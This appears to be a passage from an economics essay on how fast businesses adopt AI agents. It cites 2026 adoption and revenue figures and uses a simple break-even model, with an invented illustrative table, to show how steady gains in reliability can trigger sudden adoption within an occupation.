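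Several figures from 2026 support them. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026). At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

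Revenue fits the theory less well. The leading companies' combined sales went from about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $90 billion by July, well ahead of most forecasts. Sales tripled while the number of firms using AI rose by about a fifth, which suggests that existing customers are spending far more and using AI much more intensively, while other firms are still deciding whether to start. This is only a rough inference, because consumers and foreign firms also pay for AI and the count of firms leaves them out.

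Sales are also an imperfect measure of value. Customers can spend heavily on experiments they later abandon, and the flat profit figure is a reason to suspect that some are. But few customers would keep tripling their spending on something useless, and a theory of slow adoption has to explain why some users adopted the technology so quickly.

Adoption has been quick where people can start without permission and check the results themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of all new mathematics papers now disclose help from AI, and that the real share is probably higher. A hospital may need years to adopt a model that a mathematician can start using in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore fits the economy as a whole better than it fits particular occupations. Their argument is also about AI's effects rather than its capability, so the models may have improved abruptly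 even if companies adopt them as slowly as factories adopted electric motors.

### How steady improvement can cause a rush

A gradual gain in reliability can produce a sudden rise in use because people compare two options and switch when one becomes better. Suppose a job takes H minutes by hand, and that giving it to an agent takes c minutes of explaining and checking. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the person has to do the whole job anyway:

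expected time with the agent = c + (1 − p) × H

Using an agent saves time on average only when its success rate is greater than the time spent explaining and checking the job divided by the time a person would take to do it. If an hour-long job requires 42 minutes of explaining and checking, the agent has to succeed more than 70% of the time, so an improvement from 69% to 71% is enough to turn a loss of time into a saving.

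Use rises abruptly if many jobs have similar break-even points. The following invented example assumes that the average is 70% and that the points follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation is 5 percentage points in a single occupation and 15 in the whole economy:

| Agent's success rate | Jobs worth delegating in the occupation | Jobs worth delegating in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1% | 16% |
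| 60% | 2% | 25% |
| 65% | 16% | 37% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% | 63% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% |

As the agent improves from 65% to 75%, its use in the occupation rises from 16% of jobs to 84%. In the whole economy, its use rises only from 37% to 63%, and slower approval and retraining would make that rise even more gradual. Programmers could therefore have experienced a real threshold in December 2025 even though the models had improved steadily and most other workers noticed little.

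Something similar may be starting in online shopping. Mowshowitz writes that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, as the agents became good enough to help ordinary consumers. He gives no source for the figure, and the number of purchases was tiny to begin with.

Faster checking has the same effect as a more reliable agent. If the 42 minutes in the example fall to 30, the break-even success rate drops from 70% to 50%. In mathematics, Lean almost eliminates the human effort of checking a proof, so a model can be worth using even if it fails nearly every time. A company can run thousands of agents on a famous problem, use Lean to discard the failures, and publish the one proof that works.
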